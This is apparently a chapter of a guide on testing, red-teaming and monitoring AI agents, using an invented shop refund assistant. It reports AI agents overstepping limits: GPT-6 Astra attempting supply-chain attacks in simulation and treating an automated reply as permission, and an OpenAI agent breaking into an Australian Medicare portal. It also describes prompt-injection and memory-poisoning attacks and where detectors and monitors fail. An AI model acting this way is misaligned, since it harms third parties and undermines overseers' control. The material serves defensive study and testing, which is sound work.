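| Network | From inside the copy, attempts to reach the live payment service, the mail server, the courier and an outside website all fail. The testers repeat this every morning and after every rebuild |
| Tasks | Every test has a permitted ending, such as refusing the refund or passing the case to staff |
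| Observation | One tester watches the tool calls and network traffic during each run, and the logs go to a machine that the assistant can't alter |
| Stopping | Both testers and the head of the refund desk have practised cutting off the copy, and any of them can do it without asking |
| Outsiders | The payment, courier and cloud companies have the test dates and a telephone number that somebody answers |
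| Afterwards | The live payment log and the outgoing mail show nothing from the copy, and an administrator has cancelled its keys |

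## Testing agents and users in operation

Once the test copy is cut off from the outside world, the testers can run the refund assistant in it for a simulated week, because some failures take that long to develop. The assistant may save a note from one conversation and rely on it in the next, pass a case to another agent, or write a summary that a busy clerk acts on without checking.

### Running a whole task

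The testers first write down the permitted outcomes and the forbidden actions. For the refund assistant, the permitted outcomes are paying a refund that is due, refusing one that isn't and passing the case to staff. Forbidden actions include opening another customer's order and saving a customer's claim as though it were shop policy. A forbidden action counts as a failure even if the outcome is permitted. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI applies a similar rule in its cybersecurity tests, where it counts any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to reach its goal as cheating, and that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of tests.

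The testers then run complete cases in the copy, from the customer's first message to the entry in the payment log. They reset the copy between runs, because a note left over from one run could change the next. They read the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, as well as the result. For example, the assistant might correctly refuse a refund, but open three strangers' orders before it finds the right one. Checking only the result would miss these three privacy breaches. Nobody can read every long trajectory closely, so software can flag tool calls outside the permitted list, and people can read the flagged cases and a random sample of the others.

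When a run fails, testers repeat it and change one condition, such as clearing the agent's memory or making a rule clearer. If they change the model and the system prompt together, they won't know which change made the difference.

Finally, testers try to stop the assistant partway through a task and undo what it has done. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents in which agents failed their users. In 25 of the 42 cases where intervention failed, the agent carried on or escalated after the user had objected. In the other 17, users couldn't regain control. A collection of incidents doesn't show how common such failures are, but testers can check for the first kind by telling the assistant to stop, and for the second by cancelling its credential while it is working. Some agents in the collection acted faster than anyone could react, so a stop button may be useless unless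 the system holds refunds for a few hours before paying them.

### How a 1% risk grows

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to an agent's steps. If an agent has a 1% chance of leaving its permitted scope at each step, it has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps and a 63% chance in 100 steps.

This calculation treats the steps as independent, but an agent's steps rarely are, because each one builds on the record of the earlier ones. If the risk at each step averages 1% across many tasks, the share of 20-step tasks with at least one violation could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. It is 1% if one task in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the others never do, and 20% if no task goes wrong more than once. When violations cluster, fewer tasks are affected, but each affected task has more violations.

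The risk per step can also rise during a task. A team that measures a 1% risk per step over the first five steps might predict an 18% risk over 20 steps. If the risk then rises to 3% per step, perhaps because the agent has run out of legitimate options, the true risk over 20 steps is about 40%. Testers can avoid relying on the formula by running tasks at full length and recording the step at which each violation first occurs.

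### Attacks that get partway

In their August 2026 paper, Zhu and Yang describe an automated attacker that learns from partly successful attacks, using a score for how far each one got. For each attack goal, they listed the tool calls that would achieve it. If the agent makes the first M of the K listed calls in order, the attack scores M/K.

A model rewrites six standard attack templates, and software runs the new versions against an agent. The model then trains on pairs of versions, with more weight on pairs whose scores are very different. Zhu and Yang tested the trained model on 141 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal that they had excluded from training.

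| Kind of work | Combinations tested | Success of best earlier automated attacker overall | Success of new attacker | Average progress score of new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 29 | 28.2% | 29.3% | 40.6% |
| Office work | 82 | 15.0% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Travel booking | 14 | 38.1% | 44.0% | 45.6% |
| Workplace chat | 16 | 58.3% | 77.1% | 81.9% |
| Average of the four | | 34.9% | 41.8% | 46.6% |

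The new attacker did better in all four kinds of work, but much of the gain came from only 16 combinations in workplace chat. Counting every combination equally narrows the gap from 41.8% versus 34.9% to about 29% versus 25%. In banking, one fixed template reached 31.0%, slightly more than the new attacker.

The progress score can also credit an attack for steps the agent would have taken anyway. In Zhu and Yang's own example, a user asks for the chat channel with the fewest messages, and the attacker wants the messages from all channels posted on a website. A simple attack failed but scored 0.83, because the agent made five of the six calls that the score counts, listing the channels and reading four of them. It would presumably have made these calls anyway to answer the user. Testers should therefore score the same task without an attack and count only the additional progress.

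The agent under attack was Qwen3-4B, a small open model that completed 31% or 54% of ordinary tasks, depending on the experiment. Each attack was limited to one planted text and one task. Zhu and Yang leave memory, longer tasks and teams of agents to future research.

### AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether the model, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public, would go out of scope when it was stuck on a hard task. No attacker planted anything in the simulation, which AISI announced on September 28, 2026.

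A model wrote 100 scenarios based on difficult hacking exercises. In each scenario, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Most runs began with a compaction message, a summary that lets an agent continue a task after its record has become too long for the model to read. One summary described more than 19 hours without progress. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, invented the result of every command, so no real network was involved. Each scenario ran five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

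The forbidden action was a supply-chain attack, which here meant getting malicious code into an open-source project outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra tried to deliver the malicious code in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Trying to deliver the code was the most serious stage, and the share of runs with any out-of-scope action, such as creating a fake identity, must be the same or higher. In some runs, the model used up its turns on simulated CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out software.

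The researchers then added one sentence to the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs that reached the most serious stage fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

The trajectories also showed, as the success rates could not, that Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs in the same ten scenarios. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A human operator who said no might have prevented some of the attacks, but the experiment didn't test that. Companies that leave agents running unattended should check what their software replies when an agent asks a question.

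The results show that Astra could take such actions when nothing outside the model stopped it, but not how often it would do so in deployment. The scenarios were designed to elicit the behaviour, and the disabled classifiers would probably have blocked much of it. Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were real, and Souly and colleagues think this may have contributed to some of the attacks. Its stated reasons for doubting its surroundings weren't always sound. It once called a file's 64-character fingerprint fake because it had miscounted the characters as 63.

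OpenAI got the opposite ranking in a simulation of its internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, while Sol received 73. OpenAI was judging its own model, but both results could be right, because most coding tasks don't leave an agent stuck for 19 hours with an apparent way out. The shop should care most about the model's record on tasks like its own, including tasks that go badly.

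### Errors passed from one agent to another

Suppose the shop splits its assistant into two agents, one that reads customers' messages and another that decides on refunds. A customer writes that a manager has approved his claim. The first agent passes this on as "approved by manager", so the second can't tell that the statement came from the customer. Each agent might pass when tested alone, so the testers also test the handover. They plant a false statement in the first agent's report and see whether the second checks it against the order record. They then repeat the test with the source of the statement attached.

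A person on the team won't necessarily catch such errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) examines three experiments in which a person worked with several agents and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents under a lead agent. The agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person could check whether results made physical sense. Three experiments are too few to give a general detection rate, but they suggest that testers should record who catches each type of error, because another agent may not replace the person's check.

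### Testing whether people notice

Testers can measure over-reliance, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily, by giving people cases where that output contains known errors. In a hypothetical test at the refund desk, testers randomly divide 12 clerks into two groups. One group sees the assistant's summary and the customer's documents, while the comparison group sees only the documents. Each clerk handles 40 cases, eight of which should be refused. For those eight, the assistant's summary wrongly says the customer is eligible.

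| What the clerks saw | Bad claims caught | Good claims wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and documents | 19 of 48 (40%) | 6 of 192 (3%) |
| Documents only | 36 of 48 (75%) | 15 of 192 (8%) |

The last column is necessary because a clerk who refused every claim would catch all the bad ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an earlier experiment that mixed false chatbot answers with correct ones and used signal detection theory to deal with this problem. The theory treats people's ability to tell good cases from bad ones separately from their general readiness to object. The usual measure of that ability, d′, is the difference between the two rates in each row after both are converted to positions on a normal curve. Here d′ is about 1.6 with the summary and 2.1 without, so the clerks who saw only the documents were better at telling the claims apart,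 as well as stricter.

With six clerks in each group, one unusually careful person could account for much of the difference. Bad claims are also far more common in the test than they should be in real work. Clerks who know that one claim in five is bad will probably look harder than clerks who see one bad claim a month, so even the 40% may be optimistic.

A recent set of user studies found that a better display doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. In a task to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then tried several ways of presenting the agent's work and built a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

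In the final study, also with 12 people, participants found errors faster with the new display, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers didn't consider meaningful. Participants who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right when they used the new display, by 0.85 standard deviations. The sample is too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the result is a reason not to judge a review screen by how fast or confident its users are. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

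It also helps to separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) does this for 122 items on which the AI had low confidence. People who saw the model's top two answers did much better than people without help when the AI was right, but not meaningfully better when it was wrong. An overall average would have made the help look more dependable than it was.

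### A false note at the refund desk

In this invented case, the shop's assistant keeps shared notes on recurring problems. The refund tool rejects late returns, but staff can approve them as exceptions. The shop's testers now simulate a week in which a false note enters the assistant's memory.

| Day | Events | Refunds wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | A customer says the shop is accepting late returns of a $180 coffee machine because of a fault. The assistant passes the case to staff, who refuse it, but it also saves the claim as a rule | 0 |
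| Tuesday | Another customer asks about the machine. The assistant reads the note and tells the clerk that the claim qualifies | 1 |
| Wednesday | The assistant adds that staff have confirmed the rule. The clerk recognises it from the day before and approves every claim | 4 |
| Thursday | Software has merged the notes overnight and dropped the fact that a customer was the source | 6 |
| Friday | The head of the desk asks where the rule came from and deletes the note. The assistant reads the week's approvals and writes the note again | 0, because she has stopped all exceptions |

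The shop has lost $1,980. A test that checked only Monday's result would have passed the assistant, because staff refused the refund. The trajectory shows that the assistant took a forbidden action when it saved a customer's claim as policy. The clerk's approval then became evidence for the false rule, so the human check made the error harder to spot.

To find the cause, the testers replay Monday 20 times, and the assistant saves the false note in 12 of the replays. They then replay Tuesday 20 times with the note in place and 20 times without it. The assistant wrongly calls the claim eligible in 17 of the replays with the note and in one of those without it, so the note causes most of the errors.

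The programmers change the memory software so that rules can come only from the help pages, and every note keeps its source and date. The clerk's screen now shows the help page that permits an exception, and approved exceptions wait a day before payment. The testers run the week again, planting the false note themselves. They check whether a clerk notices it, whether staff can find and cancel every refund that relied on it, and whether the note stays deleted.

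### What a simulated week leaves out

A test copy of a system can differ from the system in real operation in important ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no real users and no security staff responding to the attack. A mistake in its router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. An agent may also recognise that it is in a copy. AISI found that an agent in one of its sandboxes could identify the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures.

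Long runs are also expensive. On that simulated network, the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. A tester would need 299 runs, costing about $50,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. Simulating a refund case costs much less, but a week of six clerks' time is still expensive.

Tests often miss rare failures. Astra's 34 flags in 54,218 coding tasks amount to about one in 1,600. At that rate, a team that ran 1,000 similar tasks would have about a 53% chance of seeing no flags.

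Testers also can't write cases for people they haven't imagined. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, so people need to supervise agents as they run. That seems right, but the user studies give little reason to rely on untested supervision. The shop can vary its test cases by using old complaints and inviting people who have never seen the assistant to test it. Even then, it may not think to test what happens when a woman logs in to her late father's account to return a kettle he bought, and the assistant keeps asking her to confirm that she is him.

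## Monitoring a deployed system and testing the monitoring

If the daughter with the kettle contacts the shop after launch, the shop can learn from a case its testers never imagined. Monitoring covers real customers and real data, which pre-release tests can only imitate. But live conversations, unlike test cases, don't come with labels showing which are attacks and what the right answers are. The shop will learn about the daughter only if the system records her conversation and a person or program recognises that something went wrong.

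*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three workshops that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025. Practitioners at the workshops said it was often unclear what to monitor and how to respond to an anomaly.

### From a log entry to a new test

Suppose the customer with faint text in his receipt turns up in the live system. The shop can investigate only what it has recorded.

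| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The uploaded file and the text that the converter extracted | Did the model receive words that a person couldn't see? |
| Retrieved help pages and order records, with their versions | Did the error come from the receipt or from an altered page? |
| Each tool call, with its details and result | Did the assistant request a refund, and did the shop pay it? |
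| The reply and the staff summary, as displayed | What did the customer and the clerk read? |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and filter | Can a programmer reproduce the failure? |

These records come from several programs, so every program should attach the same case number to its entries. Otherwise, an administrator has to match the entries by time. Rao and colleagues cite logs scattered over many machines as a barrier to monitoring. Monitoring should rely more on recorded actions than on any reasoning the model writes out.

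The next step, detection, could use a simple rule that compares the purchase date in the refund request with the date in the order database and raises an alert when they differ. Software then ranks the alerts, perhaps by the money at stake and whether the shop has already paid it out. It should also combine alerts from the same account, since twenty doctored receipts from one customer are easier to judge together.

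A reviewer reads the case and decides whether the alert was real. If it was, someone must have the authority to hold the payment, block refunds to the account or switch off the refund tool. Afterwards, the testers remove the customer's personal details and save the case as a new test, along with the permitted outcome. False alarms are worth saving too, because rerunning a genuine receipt that set off an alert can show whether a change to the detector has helped.

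Anthropic keeps a log of this kind for its own agents' mistakes. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository, and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

### Five ways to find a bad case

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Events that somebody can define exactly, such as two refunds on one order | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Keeping the rules up to date |
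| Classifiers | New wordings of a familiar harm | Inputs unlike the training examples | Labelled examples, then milliseconds per request |
| Model-based review | Problems that depend on context, such as a summary that contradicts the receipt | Errors that the reviewing model would make itself | An extra model call for every case |
| Random sampling | Common problems that nobody predicted | Rare ones | Staff time |
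| User reports | Harm that people notice, such as a wrongful refusal | Harm that benefits the user or stays hidden | Sorting the complaints |

The shop is most likely to hear about the daughter through user reports, but a fraudster won't report his own refund. The people who do report problems also aren't typical users. One practitioner quoted by Rao and colleagues expected most people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy.

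Model-based review isn't always much better than a classifier that uses less computing. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, compares the two on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones that resemble attacks. At a sensitive setting, the classifier caught 95.5% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 16.2% of the harmless ones, taking about 8 milliseconds per request. Model-based review caught 96.6% and wrongly flagged 14.3%. The difference in false alarms was four requests, so the extra computing helped very little on this set. It might help more on cases like the misleading staff summary, where the reviewer has to compare several documents.

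### Ninety-five real alerts among five thousand

Suppose a large service receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Each day the detector raises 95 real alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so only 1.9% of its alerts are real. Reading them all at two minutes each would take about 170 hours, or a full day's work for more than 21 people.

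Catching every malicious request would add only five real alerts. Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more. At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, there would be about 500 false alerts, and 16% of all alerts would be real. The detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500 if half of its alerts were to be real.

The share of real alerts also depends on how common attacks are. At five planted documents per 1,000 ordinary messages, the rate assumed earlier for the shop, about half of the original detector's alerts would be real. Test sets often contain far more attacks than live traffic. In *CT0*, the classifier combined with model-based review had a precision (the share of alerts that were real) of 98.4%, but nine in ten of the requests were harmful. With the same error rates and 100 malicious requests in a million, about one alert in 1,570 would be real. Ordinary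 requests look less like attacks than the 210 harmless requests in the test, so the true share would probably be higher, but still far below 98.4%.

Random sampling avoids false alarms but finds very few attacks at this scale. A team that reads 1,000 random requests a day will find at least one malicious request on only 9.5% of days. The same sample works well for common failures: if the service wrongly refuses 2% of its users, the sample will include about 20 of them.

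The team also can't learn much about the detector's misses from a random sample. Each day's unflagged requests include five malicious ones and about 995,000 harmless ones. Someone reading 1,000 of them a day would find a malicious one roughly every 200 days. To measure the detection rate, the team has to plant attacks of its own.

Adding a second check reduces false alerts, but it also discards some real ones. If the second check keeps 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 86 real alerts and 100 false ones. A much larger share of the alerts they see are real, but overall detection falls from 95% to 85.5%.

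### Published figures for detectors in use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a two-stage detector that shows this trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. In auto mode, the detector decides whether the agent may take actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's results in March, reports that the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full system wrongly flagged only 0.4%. However, the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, compared with 6.6% for the first stage. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, compared with 1.8% for the first stage.

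A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses, which is compatible with a true rate between 9% and 30%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes Anthropic's warning that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from a separate stress test. The test covered 253 actions in routine maintenance jobs, such as restarting a service, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. The detector missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of the other 111 (20%). Many actions never reached the third tier of checks, but the miss rate was still 70% among those that did. Another Claude model labelled the actions and people verified its labels, but whether a vague instruction permits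 an action is often debatable. Even so, the gap between 17% and 81% is a good reason for companies to measure a detector on their own tasks.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* claimed that the detector had matched or beaten manual review on every measure, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Manual review here meant an average user clicking through approval prompts, which may not be a high standard.

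*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's detector for chat requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The detector flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. At a million requests a day, that would mean 500 flags instead of 3,800. The paper doesn't separate correct flags from false ones, but even if every flag were false, the false alarm rate would be only about 0.05%. The live flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests the detector missed.

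Checking every request takes a lot of compute, even with a small model. In one version of Anthropic's system, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second classifier that used three times as much compute per request. The first classifier still accounted for about 77% of the total compute. The final version reduced this by using probes, small classifiers that use the internal activity the guarded model already produces.

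Google has also put probes into live use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probe detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy improved further when the probe handled the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model, although the margin of error was wide. These figures come from test sets, and the false alarm rate on live traffic could differ.

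### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 was in internal training and evaluation. But it was working on the live internet, so OpenAI needed the same detection and response steps as for a deployed system.

OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, and the agent was supposed to use published statistics. According to ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then found a way to make the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server carry out instructions without an account or password.

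| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access on June 18 (June 19 in Australia) to OpenAI's internal record of it, no later than August 12 | Up to 55 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency on September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's security team reading it | About 36 hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline on September 15 | About four days |

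The first delay happened because OpenAI didn't recognise the incident, although it had kept the records. It found the case when it reviewed billions of runs after the attack on Hugging Face. A better detector wouldn't have shortened the second delay, when OpenAI knew about the incident but hadn't told the agency. OpenAI then emailed a public address for security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked that inbox once a day and that it tended to attract hoaxes.

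OpenAI's account of the damage also changed. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it said the model had retrieved credentials and internal files. In both accounts, OpenAI said the model didn't reach patients' records.

OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it urgently. Like its similar claim about Hugging Face, this is a judgement in hindsight. A fairer test would use an intrusion the monitoring team knows nothing about.

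In a later case, OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. This was the week before OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. Whether the alert shows a great improvement depends on whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), so it may find more cases in which detection took months.

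### Staging an attack to time the response

A red team can measure these delays by staging harmless incidents before a real one happens. An announced test, in which the staff know when the event will happen, is enough to check that the system records the event and raises an alert, and the team can repeat it after every software change. An unannounced test also shows how staff respond when they are busy, asleep or expecting another false alarm.

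The owner's permission for the test copy put the live shop off limits, so the owner has to sign a new page for these tests. The testers use their own customer accounts, and refunds to those accounts go to the test payment service. The owner and one other person know the schedule, and that other person must be reachable at any hour to stop a clerk from reporting a staged fraud to the police or the payment company.

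The testers measure the time from the first harmful step to the first alert (time to detection), the time from that alert to the action that stops the harm (time to response), and the share of steps that the shop can reconstruct. To measure that share, the testers keep a list of their steps, and an administrator who hasn't seen it writes a timeline from the logs. These results are invented.

| Staged event | Announced | Time to detection | Time to response | Steps reconstructed |
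|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored receipt, Tuesday morning | Yes | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 9 of 9 |
| Doctored receipt, Saturday night | No | 2 minutes | 35 hours | 9 of 9 |
| False note in the assistant's memory | No | 3 days | 1 hour | 5 of 10 |
| Staff login reads 300 orders | No | No alert in seven days | No response | 4 of 8 |

The detector did equally well on both receipts. On Saturday night, nobody was there to read the alert, so a more accurate detector wouldn't help. The shop could pay somebody to be on call or, more cheaply, have the software hold any flagged refund until Monday.

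The shop should list the undetected login as taking more than seven days to detect. Leaving it out gives an average detection time of about one day, which is misleadingly low because it excludes the worst case.

The administrator reconstructed 27 of the 36 steps (75%), but the gaps matter more than the percentage. The memory software had overwritten the earlier version of the note. The order database logged changes but not reads, so after a real theft the shop couldn't tell whose addresses the thief had seen.

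Four events are too few to estimate a detection rate. Even a detector that caught ten out of ten could have a true detection rate as low as about 74%. It would have to catch 59 in a row to support a claim of 95%. Software can send that many announced events in an afternoon, but unannounced ones take up people's time, so the shop might run one a month and vary the hour. The testers also need some honest but unusual cases, such as a customer who returns six kettles after a cancelled wedding, to see how the detector handles them.

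Another useful test is to stop one program from sending its logs for an hour. Unless something checks that entries are still arriving, the monitoring team can't tell a logging failure from a period with no activity.

### Drift after an update

A system's behaviour can change after an update to its model, data or prompt, even if nobody attacks it. This change, called drift, may be too small to notice in individual conversations.

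A shop can detect when its assistant starts refusing more valid refunds by running the same tests every night. Suppose it keeps 100 old complaints from customers who were owed a refund, the assistant normally refuses about four of them, and one night it refuses 11. If the true refusal rate were still 4%, chance would produce 11 or more refusals on about one night in 450, so the shop should look for a cause. An alarm set at nine or more refusals would go off by chance about seven times a year.

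A rise in the refusal rate from 4% to 6% would rarely stand out on a single night. Over a week it would mean about 42 refusals where the shop expects 28, which is hard to explain by chance. Practitioners at the workshops wanted agreed thresholds of this kind, and Rao and colleagues quote one who asked whether anyone had established a baseline. The shop should run the tests for a couple of weeks before launch to learn how much the rate normally varies.

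To find the cause, programmers restore the old system prompt, the old help pages and the old model, one at a time, and rerun the 100 complaints after each change. This works only if they have kept the old versions, and the model's provider may have withdrawn the old one by then.

Fixed tests can't reveal a change in what customers send. If the shop starts selling in Portugal, the same 100 test complaints will give the same results even if the assistant misunderstands half of the new customers. It can help to record a few simple quantities each week, such as the share of messages in each language and the share of cases that go to staff.

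Detectors need testing as much as the assistant does. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and a product change can easily make inputs longer. If the shop starts letting customers upload whole order histories, its testers should hide a known attack deep in a long file and check that the detector still finds it.

### Privacy and missing records

A complete log would contain every customer's address, receipts and complaints, so it would attract thieves. The shop can mask names and card numbers before storing a conversation, limit who can open the log, and record each time someone opens it. Masking doesn't guarantee anonymity. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's activities can help outsiders identify its user. Removing those details would protect customers better but make an attack harder to reconstruct.

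Some activity never reaches the log. If a clerk pastes a complaint into a chatbot on her own phone to get help with a decision, the shop has no record of it. The model provider holds logs that the shop can't see, and the law or the provider's promises to other customers may prevent it from sharing them.

The shop also has to decide how long to keep its records. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, its August review would have found nothing. Keeping everything for a year would make such reviews possible, but a thief could then steal a year of conversations. One compromise is to delete ordinary conversations after 30 days but keep tool calls, decisions, version numbers and the full record of any flagged case for a year. If the daughter complains in the sixth week and her conversation was never flagged, the shop can see that the assistant never issued the refund, but not what she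 told it about her father.

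## Combining, reporting and retesting the findings

By the end of the ten days, the shop's two testers have a long list of findings, some of which may describe different aspects of the same failure. For example, if the model treats a false statement about returns as true, that could explain a refund on a late order that the testers recorded separately. Before anyone makes repairs, the testers have to work out which findings belong together and where the shop can stop the harm most reliably.

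### Locating one failure

In this invented case, an outsider posts a comment under the shop's help page on returns, claiming that the shop accepts late returns of a certain coffee grinder. In the test copy, the assistant then refunds $90 for a grinder long past its return date. The testers save everything that went into that run and try to reproduce it in four settings.

| Setting | Test | Result |
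|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Send the model the shop's rules, a late order and the comment as one text, 200 times | The model asks for the refund 40 times (20%) |
| Application | Ask about late orders through the customer's page 1,000 times, with the comment under the help page | Retrieval fetches the comment 300 times, the model follows it in 60 of those runs, and the refund tool permits 30 refunds |
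| Infrastructure controls on | Repeat the 30 permitted requests with a credential as restricted as the live one | All 30 go through, because the credential allows refunds of up to $100 |
| Operation | Put the comment in the model's input 200 times with the detector running | The detector flags 80 runs (40%) |

If a failure occurs in the bare model but not in the application, the testers need to find out what stopped it, because it might have been an accident, such as a search ranking that changes the next time staff edit a page. A failure that appears only in the application probably comes from the system prompt, retrieval or a tool, and one that appears only in operation probably comes from memory, new data or the staff.

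The tool's code explains this result. The tool rejects late orders when it finds a purchase date, but treats a missing date as a recent purchase. Half of the test orders came from an old database that keeps the date in a different field, so the tool finds no date for them. Programmers can correct this quickly, and the correction also protects against doctored receipts, because every automatic refund passes through the tool.

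Retraining the model would be a much weaker repair. If it cut the 20% to 5%, a fraudster who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 53% chance of at least one refund. Keeping outsiders' comments out of the search index is also worth doing, because a date check can't stop the comment from producing a false promise in the chat or misleading a clerk. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one weakness may need several repairs. Microsoft's red team identifies the risks but leaves the repairs to the product teams, who therefore need enough detail to reproduce each failure.

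### The chance that the whole chain succeeds

Before the repair, one attempt succeeds with probability

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.03, or 3%.

The multiplication works because the testers counted each step only among runs that had passed the previous step. If they had tested the tool on unrelated orders, its 50% might not apply to the requests the model makes, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 6%.

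By the formula for repeated attempts, 100 independent attempts give the fraudster a 95% chance of at least one refund. Now suppose the detector flags each attempt with probability 40%, whether or not it succeeds, and a flag ends the attack. Let q be the chance that he gets a refund before any flag. His next attempt succeeds without a flag with probability 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018. With probability 0.97 × 0.6 = 0.582, it fails without a flag and he is back where he started. Therefore

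q = 0.018 + 0.582q,

and solving for q gives

q = 0.03·0.6 / (1 − 0.97·0.6) = 0.018 / 0.418, or 4.3%.

Attacks end after 2.4 attempts on average, so the attacker almost never gets near 100. The detector therefore looks about as good as a repair, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent.

| Assumption | At least one refund in 100 attempts, no detector | Undetected refund within 100 attempts, with detector |
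|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 95% | 4.3% |
| The fraudster has one late order, so the tool gives the same answer every time | 50% | 4.1% |
| The detector can flag an attempt only if the model reads the comment | 95% | 13% |
| The detector always flags 40% of comments and never flags the rest, and he reuses one comment | 95% | 57% |

The last row is quite plausible, since software that scans text often gives the same result for the same text. The testers can check by sending one unflagged comment through the detector another 20 times. If the detector never flags it, 57% is a better estimate than 4.3%. The third row also matters, because the testers measured the 40% with the comment already in the model's input. In 70% of real attempts, retrieval doesn't fetch the comment, so the detector may have nothing to flag.

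The 4.3% chance of a loss also depends on a flag ending the attack. If an attacker has ten accounts and can use each one until its first flag, the chance rises to 36%. If the payment goes out before anyone reads the alert, flagged refunds lose money too, and the chance for one account rises to 7.2%.

### Severity

The severity of a failure depends on its consequences, how easy it is to cause (the access, skill and number of attempts required), and how many people or systems it affects, so its probability alone doesn't show how much it matters. A doctored receipt affects one conversation, while a comment under a help page can affect every customer who asks about returns. If 1,000 customers with late orders asked, about 30 would get refunds the shop didn't owe.

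Organisations often rate such factors from 1 to 5 and multiply them. The shop's ratings here are invented.

| Finding | Consequence | Ease | Reach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false comment leads to late refunds | 2 | 3 | 5 | 30 |
| A stolen staff login exposes customers' addresses | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| The assistant refuses honest customers with blurred photographs | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

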